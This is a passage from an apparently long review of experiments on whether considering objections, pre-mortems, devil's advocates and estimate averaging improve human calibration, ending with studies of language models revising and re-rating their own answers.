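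Allwood and Granhag (1996) posed the most direct challenge in *The Effects of Arguments on Realism in Confidence Judgments*. Before rating their confidence, people in the first experiment read an argument, supplied by the researchers, for or against the answer they had chosen. In some conditions they also read a rebuttal of that argument. Calibration tended to improve and overconfidence to increase, but the only significant effect was greater overconfidence in one of the four conditions.

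Calibration and overconfidence can move in opposite directions like this. Suppose someone gives half of their answers 60% confidence and the other half 90%, and 75% of each half are right. Average confidence equals accuracy, so overconfidence is zero, but confidence in each half is 15 points away from accuracy. If the person now gives every answer 80%, overconfidence rises to 5 points, while the gap in each half shrinks to 5.

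Allwood and Granhag's second experiment compared arguments that people thought up against their own answers, arguments that the researchers supplied, and no arguments at all. The match between confidence and accuracy did not differ between the three conditions. People rated the supplied arguments as stronger than their own, but the supplied arguments helped no more. People may therefore make little use of good objections even when someone else provides them, so being bad at inventing objections to their own answers was probably not the whole problem in 1980.

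Listing reasons has worked better with predictions about people's own lives. Stephen Hoch (1985) asked business students to predict how their job searches would turn out. Students who first wrote down why an outcome might not happen made more accurate predictions, while writing down why it would happen made no difference. This setting favours the technique, because almost anything that lowers an overoptimistic student's expectations will make their predictions more accurate. Hanson's extension of Hoch's study used a small sample from a single degree programme.

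*Considering the Opposite* (1984), by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, gave the technique its name but did not measure calibration, since it had no accuracy figure to compare with anyone's confidence. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Readers normally rate the study that agrees with them as better and come away more convinced. This still happened when they were told to be fair and unbiased, but not when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had gone against their view. That is good evidence that a specific instruction can work where a general appeal fails.

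### Other alternatives, and missing information

An objection can help even if it does not argue for the exact opposite of what someone believes. Earlier research had found that people who explain why something might happen come to think it more likely. In three experiments, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) asked some people to explain one possible outcome of an event and others to explain two. Explaining a second outcome reduced this bias even when it was not the opposite of the first, provided that people found it plausible. For example, people who had explained why a team might finish first could become less biased by also explaining why it might finish second. Hirt and Markman measured how much the explanations changed people's likelihood judgements, not whether those judgements matched results. But their finding about plausibility suggests that asking people to argue for a far-fetched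 alternative may leave calibration unchanged.

Walters, Fernbach and colleagues argued in *Known Unknowns* that supporting and contradicting reasons both leave out what people don't know. People judge by the evidence they have and forget how much they lack. An American official in 2002 might have had plenty of evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction without considering that nobody knew why Saddam Hussein was obstructing the inspectors. Noticing that gap should make the official less sure, even though it adds no evidence for either side.

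In their first study, 134 students answered ten two-option questions and, for three of them, listed whatever made them more or less confident. This task was close to the 1980 instruction to write reasons of both kinds. It had no detectable effect on confidence, accuracy or overconfidence compared with the other seven questions. Students who cited missing information were less confident and less overconfident than students who cited facts they knew, but that could be because unsure people mention what they don't know.

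The other two studies tested the idea by experiment. In Study 2, 254 people answered eight questions with four options each. One group wrote two reasons in favour of options they had rejected. Another listed two things they didn't know that would help them decide. For instance, someone asked which of four cars had the largest engine might write that they didn't know what a Mazda CX-5 was. In Study 3, 250 people answered ten two-option questions normally, then ten more for which they also wrote one of the two kinds of list.

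| Study and task | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no list | 37.6% | 61.1% | 23.5 |
| Study 2, reasons for other options | 44.2% | 61.4% | 17.2 |
| Study 2, missing information | 41.3% | 56.8% | 15.5 |
| Study 3, reasons for the other option (before → after) | 63.5% → 62.6% | 68.0% → 66.0% | 4.5 → 3.4 |
| Study 3, missing information (before → after) | 62.3% → 62.0% | 67.8% → 62.8% | 5.5 → 0.8 |

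In Study 2, considering other options did not lower confidence. Overconfidence fell because people got more questions right, as it mostly had in Koriat and colleagues' first experiment. (Walters and colleagues give the accuracy in that experiment as 69.7%, but that was the average confidence, and accuracy was 66.9%.) In Study 3, considering other options lowered confidence by 2 points, left accuracy about the same and did not significantly reduce overconfidence.

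Listing missing information significantly reduced overconfidence in both studies. It also lowered confidence more than considering the alternative did, though this difference was clear only in Study 3 and fell just short of significance in Study 2. It is less certain that listing missing information reduces overconfidence more, since the two techniques did not differ significantly on that measure in either study.

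In Study 3, Walters and colleagues drew questions at random from nine subjects to avoid selecting unusually tricky ones. People were overconfident in four subjects, such as the calories in food, and slightly underconfident on average in the other five, such as the populations of US states. Listing missing information cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 in the first four subjects. It made almost no difference in the other five, where underconfidence went from 2.6 points to 3.9. A good correction should lower confidence mainly where it is too high, as this one did, though the difference between the two sets of subjects just missed significance (p = 0.063).

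A correction that works by subject might still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In Study 1, a given participant tended to be more accurate but less confident on questions where their reasons were more about missing information. If that held generally, thinking about unknowns would lower confidence more in right answers than in wrong ones, which would make discrimination worse. The researchers had not predicted this result, and it comes from only three questions, so it may be specific to them.

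Walters and colleagues also expect the technique to work only for people who know enough to recognize what they are missing. For example, someone who doesn't know that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium won't list Iraq's supply of them as an unknown.

### When ten objections are worse than two

Asking people for more objections can strengthen their original belief, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). They studied hindsight bias, which *Hindsight Bias* (2012) defines as the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. For example, a voter who gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning in August 2008 might later recall having given him at least 80%.

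Students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won, some read that the Gurkhas had won, and the rest read no outcome. In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, those who had read an outcome then listed zero, two or ten ways the other side could have won. They also estimated how likely they would have thought that outcome if they hadn't been told who won.

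Students who had not read the outcome gave each side a 48% chance on average. Those who knew the outcome and listed nothing gave the winner 58%, the usual hindsight bias. Those who tried to list ten alternatives gave it 68%, which made the bias about twice as large. Those who listed two gave it 54%, but this was not significantly different from 58%, so listing two did not clearly reduce the bias. The first experiment, with 56 students, found a similar pattern. Students who did not know the outcome gave one side a 55% chance of winning. Students who had read that this side lost gave it 45% after listing two ways it could have won and 24% after trying to list ten.

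Sanna and colleagues explain this by ease of retrieval, the idea that people judge by both what thoughts come to mind and how easily they come. Because it is hard to think of ten ways the war could have gone differently, people infer that there can't be many, and the actual outcome starts to look inevitable. In the second experiment, students found it harder to list ten alternatives than two, and those who found the task harder gave the actual outcome a higher probability.

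The idea comes from a 1991 experiment in which Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six. When the researchers played music and led people to blame it for the difficulty, those asked for twelve rated themselves as more assertive. This reversal is the best evidence that the feeling of difficulty matters, since the number of examples was the same with and without the music.

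Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson (2018) combined 263 studies of ease of retrieval in a meta-analysis. They found a medium-sized average effect, but also signs that unpublished null results had inflated it by up to a third. Feelings of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, so something else must be contributing. For example, the later items on a long list may be worse. Someone's ninth way for the Gurkhas to win is probably less convincing than their first, and weak arguments can make the whole list look weaker. The hindsight experiments themselves need independent replication more than most, because journals later retracted several of Sanna's other papers over problems with the data.

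Backfire may also be partly reasonable, because a person who searches hard for ten alternatives and finds seven has some evidence that there are not many. In the first experiment, students asked to list ten thoughts listed 6.7 on average.

Hindsight experiments don't directly measure calibration. They compare people who know an outcome with people who don't, and use the second group's average guess as the standard, even though that guess could be badly calibrated. If a voter gave a candidate a 60% chance before an election and later recalls giving 80%, the voter's calibration depends on the 60%. Hindsight bias probably affects calibration indirectly, because people who feel they knew it all along will see little need to lower their confidence next time. But a method could reduce hindsight bias without improving forecasts.

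The 1980 experiments give some reason to doubt that difficulty in listing counterarguments raises confidence in quiz answers. Koriat and colleagues noted that people found it harder to write a single contradicting reason than to write one supporting and one contradicting reason. If difficulty raised confidence, confidence should have risen most in the group that wrote only a contradicting reason, but it fell slightly in that group. In Experiment 1, people wrote roughly three reasons per question, but they had no quota and could stop when they ran out. It may therefore be safer to ask people for whatever objections they can find than to ask for ten.

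### Averaging a first and a second estimate

In all of these experiments, people had to decide how much weight an objection deserved, and they seem to be bad at this. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, removed that decision by averaging two estimates from each person. People estimated the dates of historical events. They were then asked to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think about why, consider whether it was too high or too low, and make a second estimate from that new perspective. The average was about 4% more accurate than the first estimate, while people who guessed again without these instructions gained almost nothing from averaging.

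Averaging two estimates can help when their errors differ. If the first estimate is too high by e and the second by f, the average is too high by (e + f)/2. For a positive e, this is closer to the truth than the first estimate whenever f lies between −3e and e. Suppose an event happened in 1800 and someone first guesses 1820. Any second guess between 1740 and 1820 will improve the average, even one like 1745, which is much further off than 1820. A second guess of 1840 would make the average worse than the first guess. An objection can therefore help even if it is wrong and leads to a worse second estimate, as long as it moves that estimate in the right direction and not too far.

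Over many questions the gain depends on how similar the errors are. If both estimates have the same mean squared error, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

mean squared error of the average = mean squared error of one estimate × (1 + ρ)/2

If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) by about 5%, and with a correlation of 1 it doesn't reduce it at all. A first estimate can act as an anchor for the second, which keeps the errors similar. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) showed that averaging two guesses from the same person helps more when the guesses are three weeks apart, presumably because people have forgotten the first. Considering why the first estimate might be wrong can provide some of that independence without the wait. Chris White and John Antonakis (2013) disputed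 how Herzog and Hertwig had measured the gain, so the 4% is best taken as a sign that the benefit is modest.

These are gains in the accuracy of numerical estimates, but people can average two probabilities in the same way. The person who is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 points. If considering objections leads them to a second figure of 70%, the average is 80%, and overconfidence falls to 10 points. The Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.22, which is better than the average score of the two separate figures (0.23) but worse than the 0.21 from using 70% alone. If the objections have no effect and the second figure is also 90%, averaging changes nothing.

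## Experiments on pre-mortems and devil's advocates

People who list reasons against an answer can still decide that the answer is right. In a pre-mortem, the leader announces that the plan has failed, and people only have to explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, set out the steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
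3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, working alone. They include things they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and the team goes round until it has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

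Klein mainly wanted pre-mortems to get people to speak up. In one session, a team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that software for planning air campaigns would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. A group pre-mortem can bring out facts that most of the team didn't know. But none of the steps requires anyone to give a probability, and a team can improve its plan without becoming better calibrated.

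### Where the 30% comes from

Articles on pre-mortems often repeat Klein's claim that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Klein cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the paper measured how many reasons people gave. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

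Later sources have changed the claim further. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* describes a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* describes a 30% chance of identifying them correctly, which would be worse than random guessing for yes-or-no outcomes.

A longer list of reasons does not by itself improve calibration, because people may think of the extra reasons as easily for good plans as for bad ones.

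An experiment by Gallop and colleagues, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, comes closer to testing Klein's claim. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, trained each team in either pre-mortems or brainstorming, and gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. According to Collins, expert judges found that the pre-mortem teams listed more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting the unlikely but serious problems that the real planners had missed. This is evidence that pre-mortems help teams identify correct reasons for failure, though it comes from only about 20 teams and one scenario. The measures Collins lists do not include the teams' confidence in the plan.

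In *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, Dickinson (2018) similarly reports that 111 auditors from a large accounting firm identified more and better fraud risks with a pre-mortem than with brainstorming.

### Confidence in a plan with no outcome

The best-known experiment on confidence is *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010). 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Each did a pre-mortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or was in a control group. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as much after the pre-mortem as after either kind of list. It rose again after the students proposed solutions, most of all in the pre-mortem group.

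Dickinson describes the result as a reduction in overconfidence. Showing that would require knowing how likely the plan was to work, and neither Dickinson nor Collins mentions any outcome. Even the outcome of a real epidemic would not have been enough, because all 178 people judged the same plan, and it could only succeed or fail once.

The recovery in confidence after the students proposed solutions is also hard to interpret. A team that fixes a weakness in its plan should become more confident, because the plan is now better. To measure calibration, researchers therefore have to keep the plan fixed or score each version separately.

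*Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, used a simpler plan, in which a university gives people five days to change their email passwords after a possible security breach. Fifty-three students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100, then either imagined that it had failed, imagined that it had succeeded, or did an unrelated task, and rated their confidence again. Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the others (p = 0.024). Reconsidering the plan can't fully explain this difference, because the group that imagined success had also spent time thinking about it.

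In a pre-mortem, the leader announces that the plan has failed, but the announcement is fictional and is made about every plan. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from it and would respond only to how convincing the reasons people gave for the failure were. Real people may become less confident simply because explaining a failure makes it easier to imagine, which would happen with sound plans too.

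In a second experiment, 43 students did the pre-mortem either alone or in groups. Keysor and colleagues expected the groups to lose more confidence but found no significant difference. (The poster gives an F of 0.85 with a p of 0.772. The F is probably a misprint for 0.085, which would fit that p, but neither value is significant.) The students had all read the same short plan, so they had little private knowledge to share in their groups, unlike the software team in Klein's example.

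### Forecasts, goals and real projects

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reported three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. Two of the studies used sports forecasts, which can be checked against outcomes. One was on basketball playoffs and the other on fantasy football. The third study used health goals, and the pilot used anagrams. After making a prediction or setting a goal, some people imagined that it had gone badly and listed at least two reasons. Others did the same for a good outcome, or for an outcome the instructions left open, and some did no exercise.

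People who did a pre-mortem were less confident than the others, particularly compared with those who imagined success. Some of that gap may be because imagining success raised confidence. People who did a pre-mortem were no more likely than the others to try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing their prediction.

They also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias. For a basketball forecast, that blame may be accurate, because the forecaster has no control over the game. But bad luck can spoil any forecast, so thinking of it doesn't help forecasters identify the weak ones.

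In the sports studies and the pilot, the researchers paid people according to their results, so they could have compared confidence with performance. In their poster, they describe the fall in confidence as a reduction in overconfidence but don't give that comparison. They also measured confidence by asking people how well they expected to do, for example on a scale from 0 to 10, not for probabilities. With such ratings, they could at best check whether people expected to do better than they did.

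In experiments at Michigan Technological University, 52 Army cadets worked in teams to plan and carry out six timed field exercises. They used a pre-mortem for three of the exercises and a standard military review for the other three. With the pre-mortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less prone to fixation, and they took no longer to plan or finish. This improvement in performance is useful, but performance can improve without any change in calibration.

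The same project compared pre-mortems with imagining the worst case. When 72 people reviewed their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, though of different kinds. When 82 people reviewed a more complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons.

Teams can also identify a problem and then leave it in the plan. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that held pre-mortems early in year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

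Practitioners are more enthusiastic about pre-mortems. EFCOG's *Premortem Best Practices*, by a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviews 39 real pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and credits the method with greatly improving teams' ability to identify risks. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison because the reviewers were recommending a method that the site already used. The claimed improvement again concerns the number and kind of risks identified.

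### Pessimistic scenarios and completion dates

People tend to expect to finish tasks sooner than they do, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. In five experiments reported in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested whether imagining everything going wrong would correct this error. Unlike most researchers on pre-mortems, they also checked when people actually finished.

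In the first experiment, 78 students picked an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a realistic, best-case or worst-case account of how they would complete it. In the third, 99 students either wrote both a best-case and a worst-case account, in either order, or wrote nothing. Everyone then predicted when they would actually finish. The table shows averages in days before the deadline, with a minus sign for work finished late.

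| What students wrote | Predicted finish | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: realistic scenario | 1.06 | 0.32 |
| Experiment 1: best case | 1.51 | −0.50 |
| Experiment 1: worst case | 1.37 | 0.11 |
| Experiment 3: nothing | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Experiment 3: best case, then worst | 1.95 | 1.03 |
| Experiment 3: worst case, then best | 1.17 | 0.32 |

Predictions did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. The students who wrote only a worst case took the task seriously, mentioning an average of 5.9 future problems, compared with 0.5 in the realistic scenarios. They estimated that in such a case they would finish 0.7 days late, but then predicted that they would actually finish more than a day early. Nobody in the first experiment expected to miss the deadline, but 20% missed it.

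Anchoring could produce this pattern if people fix on the first scenario they think of. In the second experiment, 107 students wrote three different scenarios in turn, and only the date from the first significantly predicted their final answer. But in the third experiment, final predictions followed the best-case date whether students had written the best case first or second, and did not significantly follow the worst-case date in either order. Predictions were somewhat later when the worst case came first, which is consistent with anchoring, but chance could easily explain the difference.

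The third experiment found no effect on average predictions, but it could easily have missed a shift of one day, which is about the size of the bias. It had about 33 students in each group, and their predictions varied by several days. Newby-Clark and colleagues reply that their last two experiments found effects with similar numbers of people, but those effects were about 8 and 15 days. Better evidence for the lack of an effect is that students' final predictions followed their optimistic dates much more closely than their pessimistic ones.

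One possible reason is that students found their worst cases implausible, and they did rate them as less plausible than the best cases. In a test of this explanation, 98 students wrote either a plausible or an implausible story about posting their income tax return, set either on 2 April or on the deadline of 30 April. They then predicted when they would really post it. Another 98 students each read one of these stories, along with the instructions its writer had received, and predicted when the writer would finish the return. The figures are again days before the deadline.

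| Story | Writers' prediction for themselves | Readers' prediction for the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic and plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Optimistic and implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Pessimistic and plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic and implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

Writers expected to finish earlier after a plausible optimistic story than after an implausible one, but the plausibility of pessimistic stories made no significant difference. Readers, who had no stake in the tasks, did respond strongly to pessimistic stories. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people are motivated to disregard bad scenarios about their own tasks. They want to finish early and assume they can get round obstacles, for example by borrowing a friend's computer if their own breaks down.

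Readers also knew less about the writers' circumstances, as the researchers acknowledge. And writers had a good reason to ignore their stories, because a researcher had chosen the ending, and being told to write about finishing on 30 April gave them no evidence that they would finish then.

Taking the stories seriously made readers' predictions worse. Those who read optimistic stories predicted that the writers would finish an average of 20.4 days before the deadline, but the writers finished 10.9 days before it. Those who read pessimistic stories predicted 6.1 days, but the writers finished 13.4 days before. Averaged across both groups, the readers' predictions looked almost unbiased because the two errors cancelled out. The writers who ignored pessimistic stories and the readers who believed them both predicted poorly, so responding more to an objection does not always improve a prediction.

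These experiments bear on calibration only indirectly, because participants predicted dates rather than probabilities. If they meant dates they were as likely to beat as to miss, half of them should have finished later than they predicted. In the first four experiments, 67%, 50%, 56% and 59% did. By this standard, the students in the second experiment were calibrated. Their average prediction was still 0.8 days too early, because those who finished late missed their dates by more than the others beat theirs.

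Using past completion times seems to help people predict how long a task will take more than imagining obstacles does. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) describes a 1994 study in which people made unbiased predictions when prompted to use their own previous completion times. Prompts to think about obstacles lengthened predictions in one study and made no difference in two others.

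In four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, people who planned backwards from the finished task, step by step, predicted later completion times than people who planned forwards. The fourth experiment also recorded when people actually finished, and the backward planners' predictions were less biased. Backward planning starts from an imagined ending, as a pre-mortem does, but people have to fit in the steps they will need without having to believe that anything has gone wrong.

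### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Some groups assign one member to argue against the majority as a devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether this works as well as a person who really disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes the design. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people shared their preference for a low award. Another person, B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed B was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both conditions because the researchers had programmed them in advance. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

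*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports in its summary that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of ways to bolster their original view. People who face an assigned critic may therefore end up with more arguments for what they already believed.

Participants in that study didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, so Nemeth and colleagues ran a second study that varied what participants knew. They knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the devil's advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know either way. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of these three versions. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that real disagreement stimulates people's thinking, whereas they can't properly argue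 with someone who is pretending. Nemeth adds that even a dissenter who is wrong can free others from the pressure of a unanimous majority.

It can also be rational to treat sincere dissent and a devil's advocate differently. A sincere colleague objects only to some decisions, so the objection itself may be a sign that something is wrong. A devil's advocate objects to every decision, so only unexpectedly strong or weak arguments should change anyone's confidence. The same applies when people are told to list three reasons. The participants therefore had reason to give more weight to B's sincere dissent, even though the arguments were the same. That difference doesn't justify responding to a devil's advocate by collecting support for one's own side.

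Neither experiment measured calibration. There is no agreed right answer to how much compensation someone deserves, and people can list more thoughts or find better solutions without assigning better probabilities. To test whether sincere dissent improves calibration, researchers would have to use questions with known answers and record confidence before and after the objection.

Devil's advocacy may improve a group's reasoning in other ways. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared it with dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan against a counterplan built on opposing assumptions. Among 25 groups working on a complex planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan.

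## Experiments in which language models criticised their own answers

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described the basic loop of self-critique. The model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and rewrites the answer using the feedback. It repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. The loop needs three prompts and no training.

Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that such loops often made reasoning worse. Four models answered school maths problems and common-sense questions, reviewed their answers, and answered again. Accuracy fell in all four models on both kinds of question. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on the maths problems, and to 89% after a second round. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on the common-sense questions, perhaps because the wrong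 options sounded plausible and the request for a review pushed the model towards one of them.

Huang and colleagues traced many of the gains reported in earlier studies to two flaws. Some studies used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Others gave the model important instructions only in the feedback prompt. On one writing task, Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempts scored 82 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.

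Later work has narrowed this conclusion to certain tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five newer models revise their answers without outside help. The clearest gains came on satisfiability puzzles, in which the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these puzzles rose from 76% to 94%, and it didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35% to 34.5%.

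We would expect this from the likelihood ratio. A model that correctly substitutes its values into the formula finds a violation only when the answer is wrong. Most questions have no such check. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much like a critic who objects to everything. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model on that reasoning benchmark, improved only from 80.9% to 82.3% accuracy on the open-ended questions. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning, leaving fewer errors for a second pass to fix.

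### Repaired and spoiled answers

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models and counted separately the wrong answers they corrected and the right answers they made wrong when revising. The benchmarks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school maths) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). Accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

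Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − as

Revision raises accuracy only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, r is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that it makes wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so r must be more than nine times s.

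| Model and benchmark | First answers right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
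| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed a far larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to begin with.

That gain is probably weak evidence about self-criticism. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) got 81% on GSM8K with a plain prompt from Llama-3-8B, the slightly older version of the same model. A starting accuracy of 17% suggests a problem with the first attempts, such as answers that were cut off or in the wrong format. If so, the second pass mostly made up for a poor first one, as in the studies that Huang and colleagues criticized.

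The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell with all five, and fell least with a neutral instruction to double-check. When the instruction pushed harder for a different answer, the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

A model's confidence in its first answer was a weak guide to whether it should revise that answer. Zhang tested simple rules that triggered a revision based on a measure of this confidence. The median gain over keeping every first answer was 0.4 points on BoolQ, 0.1 on GSM8K and zero on Corr2Cause. The rules beat both keeping every answer and revising every answer in only 15 of 46 runs. Part of the reason is that low confidence can indicate that an answer is doubtful without indicating that the model can correct it. Rules based on the format of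 the first answer gained more on GSM8K (0.6 points) and Corr2Cause (1.1), though Zhang tested them on a different selection of models.

More complex rules, which combined confidence with other features of the first answer, sometimes did much better. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ with its first answers, 72.3% with all its revisions and 86.0% with only the revisions that one of these rules selected. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records are not enough to confirm that the questions used to fit each rule were always separate from those used to test it.

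### Changing the confidence instead of the answer

All of these results concern accuracy. Calibration should be easier to improve, because a model that detects a possible mistake can lower its confidence without finding the right answer. Elenjical and colleagues found some sign of this when they asked people to read the reasoning of Qwen3-8B. Where the model had made an error under ordinary prompts, its reasoning explicitly acknowledged that something might be wrong 51% of the time and identified the mistake 28% of the time, but the answer improved only 16% of the time. Such doubts would help calibration only if they appeared less often when the answer was right, and these figures cover only errors.

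In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-critique improves stated confidence. They showed the model the question and its earlier response, and told it to reassess both, considering ambiguities, logical steps and anything it had overlooked. The model then had to give a new answer and confidence from 0% to 100%, with a lower figure if it was unsure of the refined answer. These instructions are milder than consider-the-opposite because they don't require the model to give a reason why its answer is wrong.

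The researchers repeated the critique for five rounds, and the input to each round included all the model's earlier responses. They tested Llama, Qwen, and a distilled version of each, trained on the output of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Two of the benchmarks consisted of single-fact questions (ComparisonQA and TriviaQA), two of questions that require combining several facts (StrategyQA and HotpotQA), and two of maths problems (MATH-500 and MATH-Perturb). The models reported confidence in their answer in some runs and uncertainty about the question as a whole in others.

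Zong and colleagues also give exact figures for Qwen and its distilled version on three of the benchmarks. The table shows confidence in the answer before and after self-critique.

| Model and benchmark | Share right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ComparisonQA | 69.7% → 68.4% | 0.195 → 0.238 | 0.628 → 0.630 |
| Qwen, StrategyQA | 65.1% → 62.9% | 0.226 → 0.238 | 0.612 → 0.603 |
| Qwen, MATH-Perturb | 37.8% → 37.4% | 0.609 → 0.610 | 0.571 → 0.578 |
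| Distilled Qwen, ComparisonQA | 52.4% → 52.3% | 0.326 → 0.327 | 0.598 → 0.602 |
| Distilled Qwen, StrategyQA | 58.5% → 57.6% | 0.261 → 0.278 | 0.559 → 0.541 |
| Distilled Qwen, MATH-Perturb | 65.1% → 65.1% | 0.480 → 0.516 | 0.274 → 0.271 |

Self-critique didn't lower the ECE in any of these six cases. The clearest change was Qwen's on ComparisonQA, where the ECE rose by 4.3 points while accuracy fell by only 1.3. If Qwen was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence must have risen by about 3 points. The AUROC hardly changed, so the extra confidence was spread across right and wrong answers alike.

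By contrast, self-critique seems to have had no effect on the distilled model on ComparisonQA. When the model reported uncertainty instead of confidence, its ECE was 0.331 before self-critique and 0.330 after. Confidence in individual answers may have risen for some and fallen for others without changing the averages, but any such changes improved neither calibration nor discrimination.

The distilled model's maths figures are odd. A model that is right 65% of the time can be overconfident by at most 35 points on average, so an ECE of 0.48 means that it also gave very low confidence to many right answers. The AUROC of 0.27 is further evidence of this. Either the model's confidence was badly inverted or the software misread some of its percentages, and neither would make this a good test of self-critique.

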